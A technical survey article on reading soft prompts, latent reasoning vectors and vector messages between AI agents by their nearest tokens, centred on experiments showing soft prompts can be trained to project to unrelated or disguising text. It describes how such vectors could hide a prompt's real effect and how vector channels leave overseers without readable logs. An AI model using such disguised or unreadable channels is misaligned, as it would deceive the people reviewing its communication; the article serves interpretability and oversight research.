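# Misleading nearest-token readings of soft prompts and of vector messages between AI agents

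## How a vector is read as its nearest token

A language model receives text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Normally each vector comes from a fixed list inside the model, so anyone can look up what it stands for. But the model accepts any vector of the right size. Researchers can train new vectors by gradient descent, or copy them out of one model and feed them to another, and these vectors can greatly change the model's behaviour without matching any word. To find out what such a vector means, people often find the closest entry on the list and report its word. This nearest-token reading takes very little computation, but researchers have disagreed since 2021 about how useful it is.

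### Tokens, embeddings and the output matrix

A language model's vocabulary is a list of tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The model stores a vector for each token, called the token embedding, and looks it up before the first layer. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and each embedding in its largest version consists of 1,600 numbers. A model's layers then change the embeddings, and the vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into one score per token. Each score is the dot product of the hidden state and the token's entry in the output matrix, computed by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

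GPT-2 is a "tied" model, meaning it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Untied models learn a separate matrix for each. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied and DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2 as untied.

The difference between input and output vectors matters for anyone who compares vectors with tokens. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between each token's input and output vectors in untied models. The average cosine was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the vectors were nearly perpendicular on average. Fitting the best linear map from one space to the other raised the cosine only to 0.574 and 0.518, respectively. *Representational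 Capacity* (2026) reports the same near-orthogonality in several untied models. Tied models use one matrix for both input and output. Lopardo and colleagues found that the tied OLMo matrix resembles an untied output matrix more than an untied input matrix, because the output layer supplies about 70% of the gradient early in training. A tied model's "input embeddings" are therefore shaped mostly by their role in predicting tokens.

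### Soft prompts

The vectors that people have most often tried to read this way are soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that sits in a model's input, usually in front of the text, and makes the model do a task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, gave the standard recipe, using Google's T5 models:

1. Freeze all the weights of the model.
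2. Look up the embeddings of the input text, which gives a matrix Xₑ with one row per token.
3. Put a matrix Pₑ of p trainable rows in front of it, so that the model processes [Pₑ; Xₑ].
4. Compute the task loss, −log Pr(Y | [Pₑ; Xₑ]), where Y is the correct answer.
5. Send the gradient back through the frozen layers and update Pₑ, and nothing else.

For the 11-billion-parameter T5, a prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 trainable numbers. Prompt tuning this model with 100 vectors matched the results of retraining the whole model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The method is still in use. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts of 256 vectors to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding or agent tasks. In 22 of 23 settings, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the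 gain from reinforcement learning.

No term in the loss ties the rows of Pₑ to the vocabulary. The rows may start as random numbers or as copies of token embeddings, but training can then move them anywhere in the space that improves the model's performance on the task.

### Three measures of "nearest"

Nearest-token projection replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest to it. The resulting token sequence is the projected text. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the operation, which chooses the token whose embedding e minimises D(e, v), where v is the vector and D is a measure of distance. Three measures are common.

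- Dot product: choose the token with the largest e · v.
- Cosine: choose the token with the largest (e · v) / (‖e‖ ‖v‖), where ‖e‖ is the length of e.
- Euclidean distance: choose the token with the smallest ‖e − v‖.

Lester and colleagues used cosine. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, defined their projection by the dot product, but used squared Euclidean distance in the training loss that pulled their vectors towards chosen tokens. It is easy to treat these as interchangeable, and they are not. Take a made-up vocabulary of three tokens in two dimensions, and the vector v = (2, 2):

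| Token | Embedding | Dot product with v | Cosine with v | Distance from v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (5, 0) | **10** | 0.71 | 3.61 |
| salt | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | **1.00** | 2.12 |
| green | (2, 1) | 6 | 0.95 | **1.00** |

The dot product gives "river", cosine gives "salt" and Euclidean distance gives "green" because the three measures treat embedding length differently. Cosine depends only on direction, and the embedding of "salt", though short, points in exactly the same direction as v. The dot product favors long embeddings. Euclidean distance falls in between, since ‖e − v‖² = ‖v‖² − 2(e · v) + ‖e‖². The first term is the same for every token, and what remains is the dot product with a penalty for long embeddings. The three measures would always agree if all embeddings had the same length, but in real models the lengths differ. Lopardo and colleagues plotted the lengths in a tied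 OLMo-1B early in training and found that they rise with how often a token occurs, up to about 10,000 occurrences, and then decline.

The length of v matters only for Euclidean distance. If v were ten times as long, (20, 20), the dot product and cosine would still pick the same tokens, but the nearest token by Euclidean distance would change from "green" to "river". Vectors this long occur in practice. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) examined soft prompts from a speech adapter, a small network that converts recorded speech into input vectors for a language model. On one Qwen2.5 model, these vectors were almost 13 times as long as the average token embedding, though on Gemma models they were about as long as a token embedding.

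A vector's nearest token can still be far from it. In the same measurements, the typical cosine between a vector and its closest neighbour in the vocabulary was 0.55 to 0.63 for ordinary token embeddings but 0.11 to 0.14 for the speech vectors. The projection still returns a token for each speech vector, because some token is always the closest. Readers cannot tell a close match from a distant one unless the projected text comes with its distances.

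### Input side and output side

Many studies multiply a vector by the output matrix and take the tokens with the highest scores, instead of comparing it with the input embeddings. The two methods have confusingly similar names. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) call them EmbeddingLens (cosine with the input embeddings) and LogitLens (dot product with the output matrix). The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced LogitLens in *interpreting GPT* (2020) to examine the hidden states in the middle of GPT-2.

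A match on the input side means that the vector resembles what the model would have received for that token. A match on the output side means that the model would favour that token as the next one if its computation stopped there. These meanings differ even in a tied model, which uses the same matrix for input and output. Nostalgebraist found that from the first layer onward, GPT-2's hidden states looked much more like guesses at the next token than like the input token. The meanings differ more in an untied model. Because a token's two vectors are at right angles, the output matrix may fail to return even an ordinary word when given that word's own input embedding.

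Krojer and colleagues compared input-side and output-side readings of vectors that come from images. In a vision-language model, a small network maps patches of a picture into the language model's input space. The researchers took the five closest tokens for each vector and had GPT-5 judge whether any of them fitted the patch. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers they examined, the input side gave a fitting word for 32% of the vectors and the output side for 24%. The rates varied strongly with model and layer. Output-side readings rarely fitted in early layers, but they fitted 60–80% of the time in late layers of the models built on OLMo. A report of a vector's nearest token is therefore incomplete without the matrix, the measure and the layer.

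### Why anyone would want the text to be right

Soft prompts are one case, and messages between AI agents are another. Agents that work in teams usually send each other ordinary text, but they can also pass vectors directly. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works on how to do this. Passing vectors saves the sender the time of writing a message out, and a vector may carry detail that a short message would drop. But it makes the agents harder to oversee, because a person can use a written exchange as a log for debugging, auditing and safety review, while a log of vectors contains only numbers. Translating the vectors into text would give the overseer a readable log again, provided that the text were correct.

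A faithful reading is a text that correctly describes what a vector makes the model do. Khashabi and colleagues similarly looked for an interpretation of a prompt that is faithful to the task the prompt solves. Words that only match the task's topic are not enough. For example, "film, review, actor" fits a prompt that makes a model label reviews as positive or negative, but it would fit just as well with a prompt that makes the model swap the labels.

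One check is the substitution test: take the vector out, put the text of the reading in its place, and measure how much of the effect remains. If S₀ is the model's score with neither, a natural measure is

share kept = (S_text − S₀) / (S_vector − S₀).

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contains a simple case. A trained sequence of vectors at the end of the prompt made a model answer in German. When the researchers replaced each vector with its nearest token by cosine similarity, the resulting string produced no German answers.

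A low score needs careful handling, however, because a true description can also fail. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their mathematics prompts worked mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the model's predictions and those of the model it was imitating. Written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1%. Some of what a vector does may simply not survive the move into words, however accurate the words are. The test is most informative when it includes a correct description as a yardstick, as Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) did in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*. They trained a language model to translate soft prompts into task descriptions and then used the descriptions as prompts on tasks that the translator had not seen. The text reached about 32% of the soft prompt's score. That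 sounds poor, but the true task description did only a little better. (Their percentage is a plain ratio of scores, with no S₀ subtracted, so it is somewhat generous.)

### Three views

Work on these questions supports three views, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One interpretation is that a vector's nearest tokens show what it means. This idea comes from Lester and colleagues, who found that a trained vector's nearest tokens often form tight clusters of related words, although the researchers could make little sense of whole prompts read as sequences.

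Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts that did a task well even though their nearest tokens spelled out unrelated text the researchers had chosen. They argued that a prompt's nearest tokens can therefore be any text. If that holds generally, the nearest tokens are no evidence of a vector's effect, and someone could even choose them to disguise it.

The last view is that people can read vectors, but only if they use a decoder other than nearest-token lookup and test its output. The translator of Kongsomjit and colleagues is one such decoder. An earlier method, which has the model describe its own soft prompt, kept 13% of the score in the same test. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adds a case from object detection. The researchers prompted a vision-language model, with the trained vectors in place, to describe the objects in the training images. They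 condensed the answers into one instruction and ran the original model on that instruction alone. The instruction performed as well as the best prompt from automated search. Because the descriptions could have come from the images rather than the vectors, the researchers also ran the procedure without the vectors and attributed only the difference to the soft prompt.

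## The case that nearest tokens show what a vector means

The best argument for nearest-token readings is that the first layer of a text model receives only token embeddings in pretraining, so the model learns to process inputs by processing words. A vector close to the embedding of "technology" should then affect the model roughly as the word does. Lester and colleagues used similar reasoning when they initialized their soft prompts. A soft prompt enters a frozen model at the same point as the embeddings of ordinary text, so it seemed sensible to start with word-like vectors. The argument works only if trained vectors end up near meaningful words and those words affect the model in a similar way to the vectors.

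### Clusters of related words

Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens closest to each trained vector were usually related to each other. One vector's neighbours were "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies". Another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", which share a meaning but not a spelling. Random vectors from the same space had no such clusters around them. If they had, the clusters around trained vectors would not be evidence of anything training had done.

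Some neighbours also fitted the task. For prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the words "science", "technology" and "engineering" came up often, and about 20% of the questions are about nature or science. The researchers suggested that a prompt may work partly by preparing the model for a subject area. They also found that the neighbours included class labels, the words that the model has to output in a classification task.

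Lester and colleagues reported that the prompts made little sense as sequences, and that in prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same nearest token. They thought the prompt might have more vectors than it needed, or that the model might struggle to keep a piece of information at one position. At best, then, the nearest tokens gave the vocabulary of a task and not an instruction. They gave examples rather than counts, so it is hard to know how many vectors had nearest tokens that fitted.

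### Vectors that keep their starting word

These neighbours could simply reflect how the vectors were initialised. In the default set-up, some of the 100 vectors started as embeddings of the class labels. A task has only a few labels, so the rest started as embeddings of tokens drawn from the 5,000 most common in the vocabulary. A vector that starts at "technology" and stays nearby will have "technological" among its neighbours whether or not it has learned anything. The random vectors cannot rule this out, because they did not start at words. A better comparison would have been the neighbours of the same vectors before training.

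Lester and colleagues also tried runs in which each vector started at a common token, and others in which the vectors started as random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Class labels still turned up among the neighbours, although each label tended to appear near several vectors instead of one. A random start contains no labels, so training must have moved the vectors towards them. The researchers explained this by saying that the model keeps the possible outputs in the prompt for reference. These results are the strongest support for nearest-token readings in the 2021 paper, but they cover only the labels. Lester and colleagues gave no similar breakdown for the topic words or the tight clusters.

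Zhang and colleagues have since examined prompts on six models and found that 84–100% of the vectors were still nearest to their starting token. On GPT-OSS, the vectors had barely changed direction, with a cosine of 0.999 to where they began. On the other five models, the median cosine between a vector and its starting token had fallen to 0.25–0.34, a turn of about 70 to 75 degrees, but the starting token was usually still the nearest.

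When a vector starts from a label and still has that label after training, the label is therefore very weak evidence of what the vector learned. For example, before training, the GPT-OSS prompt (the mathematics prompt described earlier) closed only 2% of the gap to the model it was imitating. Training closed most of the rest, but the list of nearest tokens stayed almost the same.

### Replacing trained vectors with their neighbours

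A more demanding approach is to use the neighbours as well as read them. The object-detection study *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* froze Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and trained one to three vectors for each of 20 specialist image collections, such as aerial photographs and medical scans. The vectors sat between the image and the text query. Each started as the embedding of a single space character, chosen because it should leave the prompt's meaning unchanged.

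The researchers looked up the trained vectors' nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and in a store of vectors that the model's image encoder had produced for small patches of pictures. When they removed the object's name from the query, the nearest patches showed that object, so the vectors had apparently replaced the missing name. The nearest patches no longer showed the object when the query included its name, as in the best-performing set-up. The researchers concluded that the vectors were then acting as general instructions for detection.

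The result without names is good evidence for reading vectors by their neighbours, because training had given the vectors one identifiable job and the neighbours matched it. The idea of general instructions has weaker support, since it rests on the lack of a match with the object rather than on neighbours that spell out an instruction. In both set-ups, the nearest text tokens stayed close to the starting space, so a reader who checked only the vocabulary would have missed the object.

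The researchers then tested nine of the collections by replacing each trained vector with its single nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, either a text token or an image patch, and running the model again without retraining. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them.

| Collection | No added vectors | Trained vectors | Nearest text tokens | Nearest image patches |
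|---|---|---|---|---|
| aerial-airport | 4.4 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| lacrosse | 14.2 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| flir-camera-objects | 9.3 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| wb-prova | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.1 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all nine | 8.9 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 5.3 |

The scores in the researchers' appendix do not support their claim in the main text that the neighbours keep most of the adaptation. Based on the mean scores, the nearest text tokens kept (9.9 − 8.9) / (13.1 − 8.9), or about 24% of the gain. The appendix gives 33%, but that figure covers only the six collections where the text tokens beat the baseline. The model scored lower on average with image patches than with no added vectors, because on three collections it stopped producing readable detections. On the five others where the model could detect anything, patches did almost as well as text.

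The nearest tokens kept a quarter of the gain, which is more than the nearest-token string kept in the German-language experiment described earlier. But the researchers did not test plain space tokens in the same positions. Since the nearest text tokens stayed close to the space token used as the starting point, part of the improvement could come from putting almost any neutral token between the image and the query.

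A small side experiment in the same study is harder to reconcile with nearest-token readings. The researchers trained prompts of ten vectors to make a 2-billion-parameter model add or multiply a list of numbers without written instructions. They made four prompts, one for each combination of operation and number size (one or two digits), and the model gave exactly the right result on 86–100% of new lists. Yet all 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol. The cosine was about 0.80 to 0.82, a closer match than for the speech vectors in *Are All Models Multimodal?* and close enough to reassure a reader who checked the distance. Because the reading was the same for addition and multiplication, it could not be faithful to both. When the researchers instead gave the model the vectors with a list of numbers and asked what the task was, it often named the right operation.

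### Reasoning steps in latent vectors

The most detailed evidence in favour comes from models that reason in vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two methods for building such models, called Coconut and CODI. An ordinary reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers. A latent reasoning model takes the hidden state after its last layer and feeds it back in as the next input, in this case six times, and only then writes an answer. (CODI passes the hidden state through a small extra network on the way.)

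Both methods learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, then replaces the written steps with vectors in stages until no written steps remain. CODI trains one model to reason both in writing and in vectors, and brings the hidden states of a key token in the vector version closer to those in the written version. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied each method to GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

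They read the vectors on the output side and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens for each. Then they checked whether these tokens contained a known solution. One of their arithmetic problems asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The search runs backwards through it:

1. Check that 70 is among the top ten tokens at the position where the model gives its answer.
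2. Look for 30 and 40 among the top ten tokens of the earlier vectors.
3. Look for 10 and 3 somewhere before the 30, and for 5 and 8 somewhere before the 40.
4. Count the solution as found only if every number turns up in a valid order.

The search leaves out the plus and times signs because they rarely appear in the projections. It also accepts alternative solutions, and a typical problem has several. In a more lenient version, numbers that appear in the question count as found even if no vector shows them.

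With the lenient version, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a correct solution in 65–93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, with the highest rate for Coconut on GPT-2 Small. When the numbers had to appear in the vectors themselves, the rate fell to 65% for that model and to 8–17% for the other three. Those three mostly store the results of steps, not the numbers that go into them. This is reasonable, since a model can look back at the question, but it makes the lenient search easy to satisfy. In a two-step problem with a correct answer, a single intermediate number may be enough.

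To check whether the search would find almost any solution, the researchers also ran it on solutions borrowed from other problems with the same number of steps. They drew five for each problem, and the search found at least one of the five only 2–8% of the time, so the top ten tokens are not so varied that any solution fits. This is a fairly weak control, though, because a borrowed solution is full of numbers unrelated to the question. False solutions built from the question's own numbers would be harder to reject.

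Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method comes close to that harder test, and it needs no known solution. It takes the highest-scoring whole number at each vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. Then it changes the question to see which calculation matches the new top number. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the number 10 appears later in the question. At one vector, the top number was 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the top number fell to 16, as expected if the vector held 22 − 5, instead of rising to 18, as expected if it held 5 + 22 − 10.

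The researchers tried up to three such changes for each candidate step and then joined the confirmed steps into a chain. They used 460 problems in which all the numbers were different and each fit into one token. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, they found a complete chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of its three checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. Coconut on the larger Llama model did up to 49 percentage points worse.

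This is better evidence than a match with a list of expected numbers, because the reading predicted how the vector would change when the question changed. It does not prove that the model uses the number, since the researchers altered the question and not the vector, and they call their evidence correlational. But they cite earlier work by Cywiński and colleagues, who swapped hidden states between runs of a CODI model and confirmed that it needs these intermediate results to perform well.

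### Where the recovery weakens

Recovery was much poorer on wrong answers, where even the lenient search found a correct solution in only 24–36% of cases. In those cases the vectors held a wrong solution more strongly. The altered-question method also found far fewer complete chains, with a drop of up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2 Small. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a missing chain can be a warning that the answer is wrong, but missing chains also make it harder to find out how a model went wrong.

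The lenient search also did worse on longer problems. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, it found a solution for 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. Some misses were due to the search itself. In one problem, the model merged two additions into one step, a valid solution that was not on the list of known ones. In another, the projection probably showed 30% as "30", while the known solution had 30/100. The true share of readable solutions may therefore be higher than the search found, at least for small models doing school arithmetic.

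A vector may also have a readable projection but no effect on the model's answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this on PrOntoQA and ProsQA, two sets of logic puzzles about which made-up category something belongs to. They cut the latent phase short, sometimes before the first vector, and the answers hardly ever changed. When they replaced every vector with an average over many problems, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the puzzles but fell by between 5.8 and 31.5 points on the arithmetic problems. They therefore ran their searches only on arithmetic.

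Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut, projected the puzzle vectors into the vocabulary and saw probability spread over several categories, which they took as a sign that the model was exploring several paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe later found that the top category was the model's final answer, which it had already settled on, so the interpretation was wrong even though the projection had returned a sensible token.

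*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on the model's reasoning, and concluded that the vectors serve mainly as placeholders with little readable content. That conclusion fits the logic puzzle results well but not the arithmetic results, where Coconut on GPT-2 Small lost 26 points of accuracy once its vectors no longer carried anything specific to the problem.

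### Training that ties vectors to words

Nearest-token readings worked where training had tied the vectors to words or to something a word could name. Lester and colleagues' prompts were trained to make a model produce label words, and most of their vectors started as word embeddings. The detection vectors that resembled an object were trained to replace a name that the researchers had removed. The connection is closest in Coconut and CODI, where vectors replaced written steps and the model learned from correct solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may result from this training, and that projection may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors without it. Ordinary soft-prompt training rewards only performance on the task, which allows wayward prompts, whose nearest tokens spell out something unrelated.

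## Experiments that make a soft prompt project to unrelated text

Khashabi and colleagues produced their wayward prompts by training soft prompts to have misleading projections. They posted the work in 2021 and presented it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2022. Their experiments are still the most direct evidence that a soft prompt can project to text that misdescribes the prompt's task.

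### The waywardness hypothesis

Let T be a text of L tokens and P a soft prompt of L vectors. Write ℓ(P) for the frozen model's loss on the task's test data when P is in its input, P* for the best soft prompt that training can find at that length, and proj(P) for the projected text of P. Khashabi and colleagues proposed that for every model, task and length L there is a small number Δ such that, for any text T of that length, some soft prompt P meets two conditions:

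1. |ℓ(P) − ℓ(P*)| < Δ, so P does the task almost as well as the best prompt.
2. proj(P) = T, so the nearest tokens of P spell out T exactly.

Δ can depend on the model, the task and the text's length, but a single Δ has to cover every text of that length. The hypothesis explicitly includes texts that contradict the task. It does not specify how small Δ must be, so an experiment can estimate the gap but cannot strictly refute the hypothesis.

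The hypothesis only concerns which prompts exist. It could be true even if ordinary training, with no target text, never produced a misleading prompt.

### Training towards a chosen text

To find such prompts, the researchers took the standard recipe for soft prompts and added one term to the loss:

ℓ′(P) = ℓ(P) + γ · ‖P − E(T)‖² / L

ℓ(P) is the loss on the training data, E(T) holds the token embeddings of the target text T, and ‖P − E(T)‖² is the sum of squared differences between the two sets of vectors. γ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary prompt tuning. If γ is very large, the vectors stay at the embeddings of T and the model does the task poorly. The researchers found that γ = 0.01 was a reasonable compromise for every task and target text.

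The vectors start at E(T), and training moves them to improve performance on the task. The penalty pulls each vector back toward its target embedding with a strength of 2γ/L times its distance from that embedding. With γ = 0.01 and 14 tokens, 2γ/L is only about 0.0014, and the pull is close to zero as long as the vector has barely moved. Small adjustments therefore add almost nothing to the loss, and the experiment tests whether they are enough to do the task.

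The penalty does not guarantee that the projection comes out right, because it uses Euclidean distance while the projection uses the dot product. In the made-up vocabulary from earlier, even the exact embedding of "salt" would project to "river", with a dot product of 2.5 against 0.5 for "salt" itself. The researchers therefore measured how closely each projected text matched its target. Their score is the F1 word overlap:

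overlap = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the projected text + words in the target text)

The overlap measure excludes punctuation and articles and reduces each word to its dictionary form. Changing one word in a 17-word text gives an overlap of about 94%.

### Results on five tasks

Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification datasets. Their 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks, from the Natural Instructions collection, and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large body of text for training language models. They trained 930 prompts, using three random seeds for each combination of dataset and target text. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length from the same starting text with γ = 0.

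The table gives the averages, all in percent. The drop is relative, so a 2% drop from an accuracy of 50.3% is one percentage point.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative drop | Word overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, two grades | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
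| AGNews | News stories, four topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| TREC | Questions, six types of answer | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

On four of the datasets, the prompts lost at most 2% of their accuracy, and their projected text overlapped with the target by 94–98%. On TREC, they lost 2.3% and the overlap was only 86%. The researchers suggested that effective prompts for TREC are hard to learn in the first place.

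The averages combine results for two kinds of target text, random sentences and instructions for other tasks. Across the five datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.6% with random sentences and 2.2% with instructions. On SST-5 and TREC, it fell by 3.3% with instructions. Part of the difference may be because the prompts matched the instructions slightly more closely, with an average overlap of 95%, compared with 93% for random sentences. It may also be harder to train a prompt to do one task when its vectors have to stay near instructions for another. A disguise would usually be an instruction, so the results for instructions are more relevant to concerns about deception.

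### One projected text, word by word

One target text was an instruction to write down the conclusion that follows from two given facts. Khashabi and colleagues trained a prompt towards it on AGNews, a task of sorting news stories by topic. In an example they printed, the projected text matched the target except at the start, where "Write down the conclusion you can reach" had become "Write Messi in conclusion you can reach".

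Without articles, the target has 14 words, the projected text has 15, and they share 13, so the overlap is 2 × 13 / (14 + 15), or 89.7%. With this prompt, the model sorted 88.8% of the news stories correctly, slightly above the average of 88.1% for prompts without the penalty. A person who saw only the projected text, which includes a stray footballer's name, would probably guess that the prompt was for drawing conclusions from facts.

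The other printed examples follow the same pattern. Each row below is a separate prompt.

| Task and target text | Change in the projected text | Word overlap (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, combining two facts | None | 100.0 | 89.2 |
| | "and" became a full stop | 96.3 | 88.1 |
| | "and" became "Category" | 92.9 | 89.0 |
| | "down the" became "Messi in" | 89.7 | 88.8 |
| SST-5, a sentence ending "passive sheep" | None | 100.0 | 51.2 |
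| | "passive" became "terrible" | 94.7 | 53.6 |
| | "passive sheep" became "terrible GoPro" | 89.5 | 52.3 |
| SST-5, a line of C++ code | None | 100.0 | 50.5 |
| | A comma became "terrible" | 95.7 | 52.0 |
| | The same, and a closing brace became "This" | 91.7 | 53.3 |

### Mismatched words that betray the task

Khashabi and colleagues wrote that an overlap of 94% or more usually means one wrong word and almost no meaningful difference. But the examples suggest that the wrong word can be the most informative one. "Terrible" appears in all four imperfect projections for SST-5, a task of grading film reviews, and it is one of the five labels the model must output in Kongsomjit and colleagues' version of the task. "Category" also suits a task of sorting news by topic, and "Messi" may relate to the topic of sport, though this is more speculative.

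These words fit the earlier finding by Lester and colleagues that class labels are among the nearest tokens of trained prompts. They also make sense given the penalty. A vector has to move some way from its target embedding before its nearest token changes, and such a move lowers the training loss only if it helps with the task. Mismatches should therefore tend to appear where moving the vector helped the task most.

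The SST-5 examples with "terrible" were also slightly more accurate than the exact match for the same target text, by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. In the AGNews examples, the exact match was the most accurate. The SST-5 difference could be chance, since there were so few examples and the researchers picked them to illustrate different levels of overlap. They did not report how often label words appeared among the mismatches across all 930 prompts, which would show whether the leak is common.

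Even if such a mismatch is common, it may not help a reader much. "Terrible" stands out in a line of C++ but not in front of "sheep", and a reader who does not know the target text cannot tell which word is the mismatch. The three exact matches contain no clue, and their accuracy was about equal to or higher than the average without the penalty.

### Penalty strength, prompt length and model size

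Khashabi and colleagues varied the penalty weight γ on SST-2 and AGNews, with the 32 instructions as targets. Their code lists eight settings of γ from 0 to 0.03. As γ rose, overlap increased and accuracy fell, but overlap could come close to 100% with an accuracy drop of less than 1%. The mismatches at γ = 0.01 are therefore partly a result of the chosen setting, at least on these two datasets.

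Prompt length mattered more. On AGNews, Khashabi and colleagues tried target texts of 4, 7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens. At four tokens, the overlap between the projected text and the target fell below 60%. At 14 tokens or more, it was close to 100%, with little loss of accuracy. The researchers suggested that a very short prompt lacks the expressive power to satisfy both parts of the loss.

The short prompts drifted from their text even though the penalty pulled harder on each of their vectors. Because the penalty is divided by L, the pull on each vector at a given distance is 14 times as strong in a four-vector prompt as in a 56-vector prompt. Presumably each vector in a short prompt has to move further because it must contribute more to the task, while a long prompt can combine many small moves. If so, very short prompts are harder to disguise, although a larger γ might still restore the text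 with some loss of accuracy.

To study the effect of model size, the researchers used SST-2, 30 sentences from the Pile and the four sizes of GPT-2. For each model they chose among three values of γ to get an overlap above 98%, then compared accuracy. The relative drop in accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest model (124 million parameters), 0.5–0.7% for the two middle sizes, and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). They concluded that larger models are more prone to waywardness.

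That trend is worrying because it suggests that better models may not be easier to read, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one easy dataset and one family of models, and the drops span only one percentage point. The largest model tested is also tiny by current standards. Larger GPT-2 models have both more layers and longer embeddings, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of depth and embedding size.

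### True descriptions as target texts

Khashabi and colleagues repeated the experiment with target texts that correctly described the task, writing five for each dataset. If projected text were related to a prompt's task, these prompts should have performed better than those with irrelevant targets. Their average relative drop in performance was 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for the 62 irrelevant texts. The team took this as further evidence that soft prompts do not relate to the task they solve.

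| Dataset | Drop with true descriptions (%) | Drop with irrelevant texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-5 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AGNews | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Subj | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| TREC | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The averages are close mainly because of Subj, where true descriptions did much worse. Without Subj, the drop is about 1.0% for true descriptions and 1.4% for irrelevant texts. The sample is also small, with only five descriptions per dataset.

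Comparing drops in accuracy can also hide any advantage from starting at a true description. Each drop is measured against prompts that started from the same texts without the penalty, so the baseline already includes that advantage. On AGNews, the baseline accuracy was 91.8% for true descriptions and 88.1% for irrelevant texts. With the penalty, true descriptions still did better, at 90.4% compared with 87.3%. This does not prove that a true description helps, because the two groups of texts may have differed in length, which also affects accuracy. On Subj and SST-2, the irrelevant texts gave higher accuracy.

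The comparison supports the narrower claim that a prompt that projects to a true description of its task performs about as well as one that projects to a line of code or an instruction for another task. A prompt's good performance is therefore not evidence that its projected text is correct.

### How far the claim reaches

The hypothesis requires an exact projection, but most of the evidence consists of near matches. The researchers reported average overlaps but not the share of prompts that matched their target exactly. The three printed exact matches prove that such prompts exist for some texts, and the tests with a stronger penalty suggest that they are not rare. The evidence from four-token texts is against the hypothesis. A failed search does not rule out that such a prompt exists, but the claim that the hypothesis holds for every length has no support at four tokens.

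The evidence on contradictory texts is weaker still. Khashabi and colleagues' introduction imagines a sentiment prompt that projects to an instruction to flip the sentiment, and their abstract refers to "a different or even a contradictory task". But they chose the 32 instructions to be unrelated to the five tasks, and the random sentences to share few or no words with the task definitions. They did not count how many targets contradicted a task or report results for those targets separately. An instruction to label good reviews as bad might be a harder target than an unrelated sentence, because the model has learned to connect the instruction's words with the opposite output. Accuracy did fall more with instructions as targets than with random sentences, but this is only indirect evidence of such an effect.

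All five tasks are classification tasks with two to six labels. A prompt for such a task has to convey the labels and a rule for choosing between them, which is much less than a prompt for writing code or running a long agent task would have to convey. The results do not show whether a prompt for those tasks could work while staying so close to unrelated text.

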